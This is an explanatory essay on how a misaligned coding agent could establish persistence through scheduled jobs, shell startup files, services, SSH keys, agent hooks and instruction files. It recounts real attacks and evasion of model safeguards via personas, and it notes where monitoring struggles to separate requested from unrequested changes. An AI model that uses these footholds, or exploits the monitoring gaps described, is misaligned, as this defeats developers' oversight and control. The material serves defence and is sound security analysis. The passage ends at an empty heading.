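# Could a misaligned coding agent establish persistence in its development environment?

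## What persistence is, and what a development environment keeps

In computer security, persistence is whatever keeps an intruder's access or code in place after the break-in is over. For example, an intruder who uses a stolen password to create a second account can still get in after the owner changes the password. The usual definition comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It defines persistence as the techniques adversaries use to keep access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions", and includes any access, action or configuration change that serves this end. A single instance, such as an extra account or a scheduled job, is a foothold.

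Intruders are no longer the only actors who could leave a foothold in a system. A coding agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it read and write files, run commands and submit code. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first of these agents to about 2023 and their wide use to early 2025. It cites an estimate of $34 billion in annualised spending on AI coding applications by September 2026, against about $4.4 billion in 2025. A coding agent already works inside the systems that an intruder would have to break into, so it might be able to leave a foothold there if it acted against what its developer or user intends.

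The interruption that matters most for an agent is the end of its session, so the definition of persistence needs a small extension. Here it means any change an agent makes that keeps access, code or instructions in effect after the session ends. The definition includes instructions because a coding agent, unlike most older software, acts on plain text.

### The ATT&CK catalogue

ATT&CK began as a tool for MITRE's own research exercises, in which one team imitated known intruders inside a live part of MITRE's corporate network while another tried to detect them (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). Both teams needed the same list of what real intruders do. The first version, from September 2013, dealt mainly with Windows. MITRE published the catalogue in May 2015 with 96 techniques. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Its main division, which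 covers company systems, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

The catalogue calls an intruder's short-term goal a tactic, a means to that goal a technique, and a narrower form of that means a sub-technique. For example, persistence is a tactic, creating an account is a technique for achieving it, and creating a cloud account is a sub-technique. Each entry links its method to evidence. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), which covers cron, the job scheduler on Unix-like systems, contains a short description, 19 documented uses with their source reports, and advice on prevention and detection. One of the 19 is a breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, alter a scheduled script.

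Most entries in the catalogue are based on publicly reported intrusions, and some on the work of red teams, security staff who attack an organisation to test it. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of incidents never become public, and that reports about Linux and Mac systems are much rarer than reports about Windows. Development containers mostly run Linux, so a method's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody uses it.

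A match with the catalogue does not prove malice either. One entry covers the command that displays a Windows computer's network settings, because intruders run it to orient themselves. Technicians run it too, and where they do so often, Strom and colleagues consider an alarm at every use excessive. Coding agents make the ambiguity worse, because a scheduled job, a new service account or an edited startup file may be exactly what someone requested, and a defender who sees only the change cannot tell whether it was.

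### What the harness permits

A language model by itself turns text into text. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that it cannot edit a file, run a test or retain information from an earlier session. The harness, the program around the model, supplies these abilities. In the cycle Gunsilius and colleagues describe, the model emits text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the context, which is the text the model reads. The model then reads the longer context and names its next action. The cycle repeats until the model replies without naming a tool.

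The harness also controls the agent's permissions. It determines which tools exist, what each tool may do, where commands run and when a person must approve, according to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026). *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the agent may only inspect the project in planning mode, but may edit files and run builds and tests in working mode. The harness asks the user before the agent reaches outside the project folder or runs a command that is not on an approved list. However, Docker's guide to running the agent in an isolated container, *Configure Claude Code*, notes that these containers skip the permission prompts by default, relying on the container's isolation to restrict the agent instead.

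The permissions that make an agent useful are close to the ones an intruder wants:

- Editing files can extend to the configuration files that a command shell runs each time someone opens it.
- Running commands can extend to creating jobs, services and accounts.
- Installing packages puts other people's code on the machine, where later programs will load it.
- Submitting code carries the agent's work to machines it never logs into.

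An intruder has to win these permissions. A coding agent has them when its first session starts.

An agent running as an ordinary user can use only some of the persistence techniques in MITRE's list. Many need administrator rights, such as changing the startup scripts of a Unix-like system, and creating an account also takes a sufficient level of access. Changing the shell configuration in a user's own home folder needs only that user's rights. The agent would have to gain further rights to use the remaining techniques. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, which worked extensively as an autonomous agent inside Anthropic but had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic concluded that the model still had the opportunity for most of the harmful actions under study, and that limited permissions alone could not rule any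 of them out.

### Access, later code and running agents

Three things can outlast a session. The first is access, such as an account, a key, a token or an added role. The second is code or instructions that take effect later, such as a scheduled job, a background service, a shell configuration file or a note that the next agent will read. These need a trigger, such as a time of day, a login or the start of a new session. The third is an agent that keeps running, which becomes a rogue deployment when no human knows about it or has permitted it.

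Defenders have to distinguish these forms of persistence because the remedies differ. Changing a password doesn't stop a scheduled job, and wiping a machine doesn't remove an account on another system. A running agent needs steady computing power or model access, so it leaves a trail of usage that a dormant key does not.

### Why the model itself keeps nothing

A model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change while people use it, so what happens in one session does not alter the model used in the next. Gunsilius and colleagues base a statistical method on this property. They reset an agent, run it again on altered data, and treat each run as a fresh draw from the same process, repeating this nearly 3,000 times in one application. If a harness lets a model keep notes between sessions, it stores them outside the model and adds them to the model's input as text.

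In Claude Code, for example, every session begins with a fresh context, according to Anthropic's documentation. Instruction files, which people usually write, and notes that the agent writes for itself carry knowledge between sessions. The harness loads both at the start of every conversation, and the model treats them as guidance but isn't forced to comply. A project's instruction file is kept in version control with the code, so everyone on the team gets it. Such files are the most common way to configure a coding agent. Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 32,564 open-source projects and found agent configuration in 2,853 of them. Depending on the tool, between 61.5 and 100 percent of those projects had an instruction file.

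A misaligned agent whose plan ran over several sessions would therefore have to write the plan down, which would leave evidence. Anthropic relies partly on this. Inside the company, an agent reaches other sessions through code, messages and similar text, which staff or automated monitors read. Anthropic expects that somebody would probably come across a large piece of information that spread this way to hundreds of sessions over a few days.

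That argument is reasonable for complicated plans but weaker for footholds. A scheduled job runs whether or not any model has a record of it, and adding a single line to an instruction file takes little planning.

A model's tendencies also recur, even when nothing is stored. Given the same task and the same starting files, the same model runs the same process with new random sampling. If it once created an unrequested account because that made a task easier, it may do so again in a clean container. This is repetition, not persistence, but a defender who removes the first account and later finds another could easily confuse the two.

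### Misaligned and hijacked agents

A misaligned agent acts against what its developer or user intends, either because it is pursuing a lasting goal or because it overreaches on one task. It differs from a hijacked agent, which does harm on an outsider's instructions. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its threat model, which covers actions by the model that conflict with the company's written principles for Claude or are self-evidently undesirable, even if the added risk is only a side effect. The threat model excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

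Anthropic reasons that for harm to follow, a model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed, and it estimates the two separately. Cases where people hijack a model are evidence about whether an attempt can succeed. In September 2025, a group that MITRE describes as a likely China-linked espionage actor used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The recorded actions include creating a local account to maintain access, so a coding agent can take that step on a real network when someone directs it to. The campaign provides little evidence about whether a model would do so unprompted, because human operators set the aim, split the attack into small separate tasks and used invented personas to get past the model's safeguards.

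The comparison is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. The operators had to work around the model's reluctance, an obstacle that would be smaller or absent for a model pursuing its own aim. But they also provided continuity that the model lacks, partly by running servers that stored the operation's state between sessions. A misaligned agent with no accomplice would have to rely on what the development environment keeps.

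### The example environment

In one fairly ordinary arrangement, a software company starts a container for each of its coding agent's tasks. The container is an isolated workspace on a shared machine, created from a stored template called an image. It receives a fresh copy, or clone, of the project's repository and a home folder on a disk that outlasts the container. When the agent submits a change, a continuous integration (CI) system builds and tests the code on machines called runners. Containers and runners fetch their software packages from one internal package server instead of the public internet. The agent has credentials for the repository, the package server and the model provider's service.

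| Part | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Operating system, installed tools, running processes | One task; the next container starts from the image |
| Cloned repository | Working copy of the code | One task; submitted changes stay in the shared repository until someone reverts them |
| Home folder | Agent's settings and notes, login token, shell configuration | Across tasks, until someone clears the disk |
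| CI system | Build instructions, stored secrets, runners | One build for a runner; instructions and secrets stay until someone changes them |
| Package server | Packages for every machine | Months or years of continuous running |
| Credentials | Tokens and keys | Until they expire or someone revokes them |

Some companies would have longer entries in the first row, because their developers keep one container for weeks, and some have runners that serve many builds. The home folder is on a lasting disk for convenience, even though everything else about the container is disposable. By default, a rebuild discards the home folder and engineers have to sign in again, as Anthropic explains in its instructions for running Claude Code in containers. Those instructions show how to keep the folder that holds the login token, the user's settings and the session history. Eclipse Che, a system that runs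 developers' workspaces on shared servers, has a guide to a similar setup, *Share Claude Code configuration with PVC direct mount*. Every change to the agent's configuration goes straight to a lasting disk, and the second workspace opens with whatever the first one left. Docker stores the agent's credentials in a separate volume that survives the deletion of the container.

The agent can write directly to the container, the clone and the home folder. It reaches the CI system by submitting code, and the package server only as far as its credentials allow. The home folder is a particular concern because the agent can write to it directly and it lasts a long time. The shared repository and the package server last even longer and serve many more people, but a reviewer usually checks changes to the repository, and the agent's login to the server usually has limited rights.

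Deleting a container does not cancel the credentials an agent used in it. When the company issues a credential, it chooses how long the credential will work. Anthropic requires its privileged cloud identities to authenticate again every hour, to shorten the time in which a stolen credential is useful, whereas a key with no expiry date works until somebody revokes it.

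## Scheduled jobs, shell startup files and services on the machine

A developer's Linux or macOS machine comes with several ways to run code later or to let someone log in from elsewhere. Administrators need them for backups, updates and remote work, and intruders have used all of them for persistence. The four most relevant here are scheduled jobs, shell startup files, background services, and the keys accepted in place of a password by SSH, the standard program for logging in to a machine over a network. A program with the right permissions can use them without exploiting a flaw in the system.

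MITRE publishes a detection strategy with each technique's description. The strategy lists the events to look for and the logs that record them. It usually leaves some settings for each organisation to fill in, such as which users may create services.

### Scheduled jobs

Cron runs a program at set times or when the machine starts. People use it to make nightly backups or delete old log files. Administrators can keep a list of users who may use cron and another of users who may not. According to MITRE, if neither list exists, only root, the account with full rights over the system, may use it.

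Intruders use cron because it runs commands repeatedly on a schedule. Kinsing, malware that attacks container environments, used it to download and run scripts every minute. Exaramel and Gomir, two backdoors for Linux, used a system service when they had administrator rights and cron when they did not, so they could persist without those rights.

MITRE advises defenders to look for a new or altered job that comes from an ordinary user or an abnormal parent process, followed by an uncommon program running at the scheduled time. The parent process is the program that started the one making the change. When an administrator edits the schedule by hand, the parent is normally a shell. If it is a web server, something is probably wrong, because web servers shouldn't be scheduling jobs.

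Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to refresh a test database every night. The agent runs as an ordinary user, and its parent process is the harness, which a monitoring system may have no record of scheduling anything. The job could then show both of MITRE's warning signs even though the developer requested it.

### Shell startup files

A shell is a program that reads and runs typed commands. When someone opens a terminal or logs in remotely, the shell first runs startup scripts that set up the user's environment, such as by defining shortcuts. Some shells also run a script on exit. MITRE's *Event Triggered Execution* distinguishes the scripts that apply to every user, which typically only root can change, from the personal ones in each user's home folder.

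RotaJakiro, another Linux backdoor, used a system service when it had root access and a personal startup file when it didn't. XCSSET, which infects Mac developers' projects, also added itself to a startup file, so it ran whenever the developer opened a new terminal.

Installers for programming languages often add a line to shell startup files so that the shell can find the new program, and an agent setting up a project may do the same. MITRE's *Detect Shell Configuration Modification for Persistence via Event-Triggered Execution* (2025) accounts for such edits by treating a changed startup file as a warning sign when an unexpected program or network connection follows soon after a shell opens. The defender decides how soon counts as suspicious and can limit the check to sensitive accounts such as root.

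MITRE also recommends locking the files so that only certain administrators can change them. This would get in the way of ordinary work on a developer's own laptop. It is more practical in an agent's container, because the company can put the settings the agent needs into the image. The agent then has little reason to edit the files.

### Background services

A service is a program that runs in the background, usually unattended. On most Linux systems, a manager called systemd starts services when the machine boots, and developers use it to run databases and web servers. MITRE's *Create or Modify System Process* (2020) distinguishes system-level services, which generally only administrators can create, from user-level services, whose definitions are stored in the user's home folder.

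The documented cases include Sandworm Team's 2022 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply. Several recent cases involved environments more like a coding agent's. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which spread in 2026 through packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, created services on its victims' Linux machines. TeamPCP, a group that attacked developers' tools the same year, used a user-level service.

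macOS has two equivalents. A launch agent, which has nothing to do with AI agents, starts when a user logs in and has that user's rights. A launch daemon starts before anyone logs in and runs with administrator rights, and installing one requires elevated rights too. MITRE notes that software often installs launch agents for updates and other developer tasks. GlassWorm, malware that spread through extensions for code editors, used a launch agent to stay on Macs. The intruders who compromised the telephone software company 3CX used a launch daemon, as MITRE records.

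To detect malicious services, MITRE's *Detection of Systemd Service Creation or Modification on Linux* (2025) suggests checking whether each service starts a program from a list of trusted locations and whether the user who created the service is on a list of those allowed to do so. For Macs, MITRE's *Detection of Launch Agent Creation or Modification on macOS* (2025) adds a search for programs that run at login without a valid developer's signature. This search produces more false alarms on developers' machines, because developers often run programs they have just built.

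Simpler rules produce more false alarms. *Systemd Service Creation* (Mazur, 2022) flags any new service file in the usual folders, and Mazur lists legitimate installations as a known cause of false alarms.

Coding agents routinely start background processes, such as a local web server to check that a page loads. If the agent doesn't stop the server, it may keep running after the session, but it ends when the machine restarts or the container ends. A service, however, can start again automatically after the machine restarts. So when an agent turns a temporary process into a service, a defender has good reason to ask whether the task needed it.

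### Added SSH keys

SSH keys come in pairs. The user keeps the private key, and the machine keeps a list of the public keys it will accept, usually in the account's home folder. Adding a public key to that list lets whoever holds the matching private key log in as that user, even after the user's password is changed. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (2020) also describes how anyone with permission to update a cloud virtual machine's settings can add a key from outside the machine, using the cloud provider's management tools.

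An added SSH key runs no code and takes effect only when somebody connects with it, so the machine has to run the SSH service and be reachable over the network. Users can normally edit their own list of authorized keys, but changing someone else's requires root. The espionage group Salt Typhoon added keys on compromised network devices. TeamTNT, a group known for mining cryptocurrency on other people's servers, has also added keys.

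MITRE revised its advice on detecting this technique in May 2026. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for SSH Key Injection in Authorized Keys* (2025) asks defenders to check three things about a change to the list:

- whether the parent process is unusual
- whether the account that made the change is the expected one (root editing an ordinary user's list is a warning sign)
- whether someone was working in an interactive session or the shell started remotely

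For cloud machines, the strategy also distinguishes administrators from automated accounts. Elastic's published detection rule, *SSH Authorized Keys File Activity*, mainly checks which program changed the file and makes exceptions for known tools.

Agents use SSH keys in normal work, mostly to connect to a code repository, but this doesn't require the agent's own machine to accept a new key. Few coding tasks involve letting somebody else log in to the agent's container, so an alarm about a newly accepted key should produce fewer false positives than one about an edited startup file. An added key is also of little use to a misaligned agent with no accomplice, because somebody has to hold the matching private key and connect.

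### Telling authorised changes from unauthorised ones

Most of these checks assume that legitimate changes come from an administrator or a familiar installer, but a coding agent is neither. Its harness is the parent process of the commands it runs, whether or not the user asked for them. If the agent works under the developer's account, the account doesn't distinguish requested commands from unrequested ones either. If a defender adds the harness to the list of expected parent processes, the check will allow unrequested changes along with requested ones, but leaving it off will cause alarms during ordinary work.

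Part of the remedy is to give the agent its own user account. The defender can then tell from the logs whether the agent or the developer made a change, and can leave the agent off the lists of users allowed to schedule jobs or define services. Blocking some changes through permissions is easier than detecting them.

In the remaining cases, the defender has to know what the agent was asked to do. A nightly job is unremarkable if the task was to set up backups, but very odd if it was to correct a spelling mistake. The harness handles both the user's request and the agent's commands, so a company that keeps the harness's logs can compare the two. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for System Services* (2025) similarly recommends looking for services that appear outside expected administrative workflows. For a coding agent, though, what is expected depends on the task, so a fixed list can't define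 it. Comparing the machine's files with a trusted record has the same limitation, because it shows what changed but not what the user asked for.

Some cases are hard to judge even with a complete log. A developer who tells an agent to get an application running and keep it running has arguably asked for a service. Someone who asks only for a working demonstration probably hasn't, but an agent might create a service anyway to make the demonstration reliable. That would be overreach, although the log would contain a plausible reason for it.

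Many of these judgements are unnecessary in a container because it is short-lived. In the example environment, a job scheduled for the following night would never run. Scheduled jobs and new services have so few legitimate uses in such a container that the company can block them by default and grant exceptions. The company can't do the same on developers' laptops, and a recent attack left footholds of these kinds on laptops.

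### The Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace

Cursor makes an AI code editor and runs a marketplace for the editor's extensions. On 29 October 2026, that marketplace supplied a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. As far as anyone has reported, humans wrote the malicious code. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* attributes the attack to an outside attacker and mentions no model acting on its own, but it does not discuss whether the attacker had help from AI.

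The break-in began at Fireworks, a company that Cursor used to train and run models. Fireworks exposed an access key, and the attacker used it to copy records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025. A small number of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed, and some of these evidently still worked long after the sessions had ended. The attacker used them to reach some of Cursor's internal tools, found more credentials, and used one of those to place the malicious copy on the marketplace's cache.

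According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension added the attacker's SSH key to the user's list of authorized keys, tried to switch on the SSH service, and tried to open a connection to the attacker's server through which the attacker could log in. To keep that connection alive, it set up a launch agent on macOS or a scheduled task on Windows, with background scripts that retried about once a minute. It also sent the attacker details of the machine and its user.

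The extension had no special privileges. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, notes that extensions run with the permissions of the editor and its user, much as a coding agent on a laptop often does. These permissions were enough to add the key and install the launch agent. Switching on SSH required administrator rights, and the attack mostly failed at this step. Hall also found a bug that made the extension skip the step on Macs when it ran as an ordinary user.

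Cursor concluded that the attacker could not have logged in through the connection on machines where the step failed, but Hall warned that the backdoor would be usable on a Mac whose owner had already enabled remote login or did so later. Hall's warning seems right for the hours when the attacker's server was running. The hosting provider then took the server offline at Cursor's request, which broke the connection, but the key stayed on each machine until someone removed it.

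The case shows fairly precisely what permissions a coding agent would need. An ordinary user's rights were enough to leave a key and a program that starts at login, but usually not enough to let outsiders connect to the machine.

Hall's employer, Phorion, which sells monitoring software for Macs, reported detecting the backdoor, and Cursor identified the malicious version on the day it appeared. The attacker had published it under the genuine extension's identifier, so users did not see it as a separate extension. MITRE tells defenders to look for unusual parent processes, and an editor extension that changes the list of accepted SSH keys is one. But the genuine extension also edits files and runs commands for the user, so the change to the key list would have been a stronger clue than which program made it.

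Cursor counted at most 5,000 users who had requested the affected copies. The company first named only version 2.1.313 and later added 2.1.312. Cursor traced the fault to its own cache, although Hall's early account had described a compromise of the official extension. It also found that Open VSX, the public source from which the marketplace draws, never held the malicious code. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Microsoft had confirmed its own extension marketplace and the npm package were unaffected.

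Cursor told affected users that uninstalling the extension might not be enough, because the scripts it had left behind would keep running without it. The Cursor notice set out these steps:

1. Check whether the attacker's key is on the machine, and search security logs for other signs of the attack.
2. Isolate any machine that shows them.
3. Remove the key, the startup mechanisms and any running connection, and consider whether to rebuild the machine.
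4. Replace every credential that was accessible from the machine, working from a trusted system.

Cursor supplied removal scripts that report an error if anything remains. Its quick check for the key searches for the label the attacker attached to it. Hall recommended looking for the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from the key itself, which Cursor also listed. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) gave further guidance on detection and clean-up.

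The last step matters even on a machine that looks clean. The extension collected only the names of certain settings, not their values, but Cursor could not rule out that the attacker had later used the backdoor to reach credentials. Cursor replaced all credentials in use across its own internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure, and redeployed its entire production infrastructure.

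### Where these footholds sit in the example environment

Because only the home folder is on a lasting disk, the operating system's usual storage locations decide which footholds outlive the container.

| Foothold | Usual location | What happens when the task ends |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | Container's system folders | Disappears with the container |
| System-level service | Container's system folders | Disappears with the container |
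| Startup file for all users | Container's system folders | Disappears with the container |
| User-level service | Home folder | Stays on the lasting disk |
| Personal startup file | Home folder | Stays on the lasting disk |
| Accepted SSH key | Home folder | Stays on the lasting disk |

Many containers run neither systemd nor an SSH server, so a service definition or SSH key that survives in them does nothing. A personal startup file needs only a shell to take effect, and almost every coding task opens one, so defenders should check surviving startup files first.

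Like any other Linux machine, the runners and the package server support scheduled jobs, shell startup files and services. A runner that serves a single build discards its scheduled jobs along with everything else, but a job or service on the long-running package server could remain until someone checked for it.

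## Hooks, instruction files and settings of coding tools

Many developer tools have files that work much like a personal startup file, which takes effect whenever someone opens a terminal. Some make a program run a command at a fixed moment, and others hold text that a model reads before it starts work. Files in a developer's home folder apply to every project, while files in a project folder reach everyone who copies the code. A coding agent can usually write to both folders, and the next program to read the files may well be another session of the same agent.

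### How the tools act automatically

Git, the version control program most projects use, can run commands called hooks at fixed events such as a commit. Developers use them to tidy code or run quick tests before Git records a change. Git stores hooks in a hidden folder inside each copy of a project and doesn't transfer them to other copies, so a hook normally affects only one copy. Some teams use an add-on such as Husky, which keeps hooks among the project's shared files.

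In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, a project can include a task that runs when someone opens its folder, for example to install the libraries the project needs.

Coding agents also have hooks. OpenAI's *Hooks*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, suggests uses such as catching secret keys pasted into a prompt, running a check when the agent finishes, and summarising conversations into lasting memories. The harness runs the hook's command directly. The model doesn't choose the command and may never see it.

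An agent can also reach outside tools, such as a database, through a tool server. Many of these servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from November 2024. A settings file lists the servers, and the harness starts the local ones when a session opens. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* points out that such a server has the same access as any other program the user runs and starts before the model does any reasoning.

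Unlike hooks, editor tasks and local tool servers, an instruction file takes effect only if the model follows it.

### How common each mechanism is

Galster and colleagues surveyed open-source projects and found agent configuration in 2,853 of them. They also read the documentation of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and Codex, and classified the configuration into eight mechanisms. They call instruction files "context files".

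| Mechanism | What it contains | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Context files | Project information and standing guidance | The model reads it every session |
| Rules | System-level instructions for the agent | Mostly through the model |
| Skills | Reusable knowledge and workflows | The model reads them and may run scripts stored with them |
| Subagents | Definitions of specialised agents | A separate agent works from them |
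| Commands | Shortcuts for prepared prompts | The user triggers them |
| Settings | Options for the tool's behaviour | The harness applies them |
| Hooks | Scripts for fixed points in a session | The harness runs them |
| MCP servers | Connections to outside tools and data | The harness starts or contacts the server |

No tool supported all eight mechanisms, and only context files and skills worked in all five tools. Apart from context files, the only mechanisms found in more than 20 percent of a tool's projects were rules in Cursor (72.8 percent) and settings in Gemini (62.3 percent). Codex had only four projects of its own in the sample, too few to judge.

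Hooks and tool servers were therefore fairly rare in shared code. This helps defenders, because in most projects new hooks are unusual enough that someone has time to review them. However, the survey covered only files that open-source projects publish with their code, so it provides little evidence about settings in developers' home folders or in private companies. The tools have also changed. Codex had no hooks when Galster and colleagues checked, but Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Hooks After GA*, dates their general release to 14 May 2026.

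### Research on configuration that outlasts a session

Security researchers have studied these files mainly as a way for outsiders to keep access to a developer's machine. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) divides the process into two stages. In the first, initial infection, an agent doing a legitimate setup task reads an untrusted web page and follows its instructions to write a harmful entry into a configuration file. In the second, persistence, the entry takes effect each time the developer uses the function that depends on the file.

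The second stage can last because people rarely reread a working configuration unless something breaks, a habit Liu and colleagues call "configure and forget". They also found in a user study that over half of users hand configuration tasks to agents, so an agent that edits these files is often doing what someone asked.

The researchers tested nine pairings of an agent with a code editor and got the entry into the configuration in all nine. They could then run commands of their choice through every agent except Cursor. Two major vendors had acknowledged the reports by the time the paper was submitted. The products have changed a lot since 2025, so these results are a poor guide to current versions. The separation between the edit and its effect is less likely to change. A defender investigating a strange command has to trace it to a file, and then to the session that changed the file, possibly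 weeks earlier.

Skills raise a related problem. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products now support it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, sorted the threats from malicious skills into seven categories, one of which is persistence. It has two forms:

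- The skill adds text to the instruction files that the agent reads at startup or during a task.
- The skill changes the agent's configuration, for instance to approve dangerous operations in advance.

Either change can remain after the user deletes the skill. The agent cannot tell a line the user wrote from one a skill inserted.

The evidence for this category is thinner than for some others, such as credential theft. Li, Wu and colleagues examined seven documented incidents and placed only one under persistence. It consisted of two reports about Claude Code that Check Point Research, a security group, disclosed in February 2026. One report showed that a malicious project could run its hooks before the user was asked whether to trust the project. The other showed that a project's settings could send the agent's traffic, including login tokens, to an outsider's server. Both were mistakes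 in one program, and Anthropic patched them. The agent's inability to tell who wrote an instruction is harder to fix, because the instruction files hold plain text.

A third group, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), studied plugins, which are add-ons that can bring their own hooks. In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, they tested plugins that are harmless at installation but gain a harmful hook in a later update. They made 1,000 test runs across seven harnesses, in 25 combinations of harness and model. The hook had its full intended effect in 77.0 percent of all runs and in 92.5 percent of runs on Hermes, the harness with the highest rate. No model explicitly blocked a run, as one would expect, because the harness runs hooks without requiring the model's approval.

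Each test began with the plugin installed and the update delivered, so the percentages don't measure how likely a user is to reach that point. The results do show that a well-behaved model offers little protection once a harmful hook is in place, because training a model to refuse harmful requests can't stop a command that the model never processes.

### The worm in the agents' settings

Criminals were using the same files by the spring of 2026. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of the packages those developers maintain. It resembles the package worms of 2025, but it also used these files to persist on its victims' machines, where it created background services as well.

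Wiz's *Supply Chain Campaign Targets SAP npm Packages with Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026) analysed the wave of 29 April, which began in packages for SAP's business software, and attributed it to TeamPCP. When the worm found only certain kinds of credentials, it added files to the victim's repository so that it would run again when someone opened the project in Claude Code or VS Code. According to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026), this was the first wave in the series to use a coding agent for persistence. Raj's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026) had described an earlier campaign, in February, that also tampered with AI tools on victims' machines.

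A larger wave followed on 11 May, when 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development libraries, appeared on npm within six minutes. VentureBeat reported that the campaign had reached 172 packages within 48 hours. On a developer's machine, the worm copied itself into the project's folders for Claude Code and VS Code. A hook then restarted it when the developer used Claude Code in that project, and a task restarted it when someone opened the project folder in VS Code.

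Uninstalling the infected package did not remove either entry, because both were in the project's own folders. Snyk warned that developers who had installed an affected version might be reinfecting their machines every time they opened their editor.

Later analyses found that the worm reached further. In July, Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) described a part of the worm that searched the developer's home folder for the settings of at least seven coding tools, including Gemini CLI, Copilot, Cursor and Codex. The worm added a hook to tools that supported hooks, and instructions for the model to tools that rely on text. Microsoft analysed a variant that affected more than 400 packages. This variant could use stolen GitHub credentials to add its files to a repository's branches, from which other developers would download them.

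In the example environment, each of these locations needs a different remedy. Deleting the container removes an entry that exists only in the local clone. An entry in the home folder is on the persistent disk, so the next container will load it unless the company clears the disk. An entry in the shared repository will be in every new clone until someone reverts the change, even if the company has replaced the container and cleared the disk.

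The May version installed a background service that checked whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and deleted the user's home folder if it didn't. Snyk therefore told victims to disable that service and remove the hooks before they revoked any credentials. Microsoft advised replacing credentials from a clean machine and rebuilding affected systems from trusted sources. It applied this advice to shared images and build machines too, because a contaminated image would infect every later job.

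The worm shows that criminals find agent hooks useful enough to write code for several competing tools. But counts of infected packages don't measure how often a coding agent restarted the worm, and the worm didn't need any model's cooperation to add its hooks.

### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

A case from October 2026 did depend on the model. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the company's monitoring software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following an instruction file disguised as ordinary engineering notes in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody at the customer knew how the file had got there.

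Forever Security thinks a website put the file on the customer's machine. Browsers can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and a text file doesn't set off the warnings that a downloaded program would. The company built a web page that delivered such a file and showed that the rest of the attack worked on Codex and Claude Code. The Codex test used the customer's original file in an isolated virtual machine. These tests prove that the route is possible, but not that the customer's file arrived that way.

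The file's instructions told the agent to rewrite its own configuration. With that change, the attack could have affected the agent outside the one folder where it originally worked, and deleting the original file would not have undone the change. The monitoring software intervened before any of the attacker's code ran.

This was a single attempt on one machine, reported by Forever Security, which sells protection against such attacks. The company says that about half of its customers have someone running a coding agent in the Downloads folder, a surprisingly high share if those customers are typical. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

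### What the vendors changed and what they defend

The vendors have fixed some of these problems and defended other behaviour as intended. Most of the disagreement is about the trust prompt, the question a tool displays when someone first opens a project. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, from the security company Mindgard, reported that after a user had trusted a folder, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI accepted later changes to the project's configuration without another prompt. Mindgard notified the three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a flaw.

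Anthropic held that trusting a workspace means trusting its contents as they change, and that users should rely on ordinary code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI added that frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people accept without reading. Mindgard replied that users can't tell from the prompt that they are trusting every future contributor, and that a reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a change to forty files. It wants the tool to record a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, and to prompt users again when the hash changes.

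Mindgard's argument is more convincing than OpenAI's for hooks and tool servers, which rarely change once a project is set up, so extra prompts would be few. OpenAI's concern is more convincing for instruction files, because research that Galster and colleagues cite found that teams keep revising them in small, frequent changes.

Other vendors had already accepted that a changed configuration needs new approval. Cursor began requiring it in 2025, after Check Point Research showed that approval of a tool server remained valid even when the command behind it changed. VS Code also asks for confirmation when a server's configuration changes.

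OpenAI has since adopted much the same design for hooks. Codex now ties the user's trust to the hash of each hook's definition and skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Hooks from plugins go through the same review. Datadog Security Labs found that the change does not extend to local tool servers, which still start once the user has trusted the project. The review also covers only the hook's definition, not the contents of the files it refers to, so those files need separate protection.

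OpenAI's description is hard to reconcile with the plugin study. Li, Zhang and colleagues included Codex in their main evaluation and reported success against every harness they tested. They may have used an older version of Codex, or the option OpenAI provides for skipping the review in automated runs. They had informed the vendors and were waiting for replies when they wrote.

The wording of the trust prompt is also in dispute. The security company Adversa AI tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the command-line tools of Cursor and Copilot, and found that the prompt defaulted to yes in all four. According to Help Net Security, an earlier Claude Code prompt warned that a project could run code through tool servers and offered to trust the folder with those servers switched off. Anthropic later removed that option. It declined Adversa AI's report, saying that a user who accepts the prompt consents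 to everything the project contains.

### What carries over to a misaligned agent

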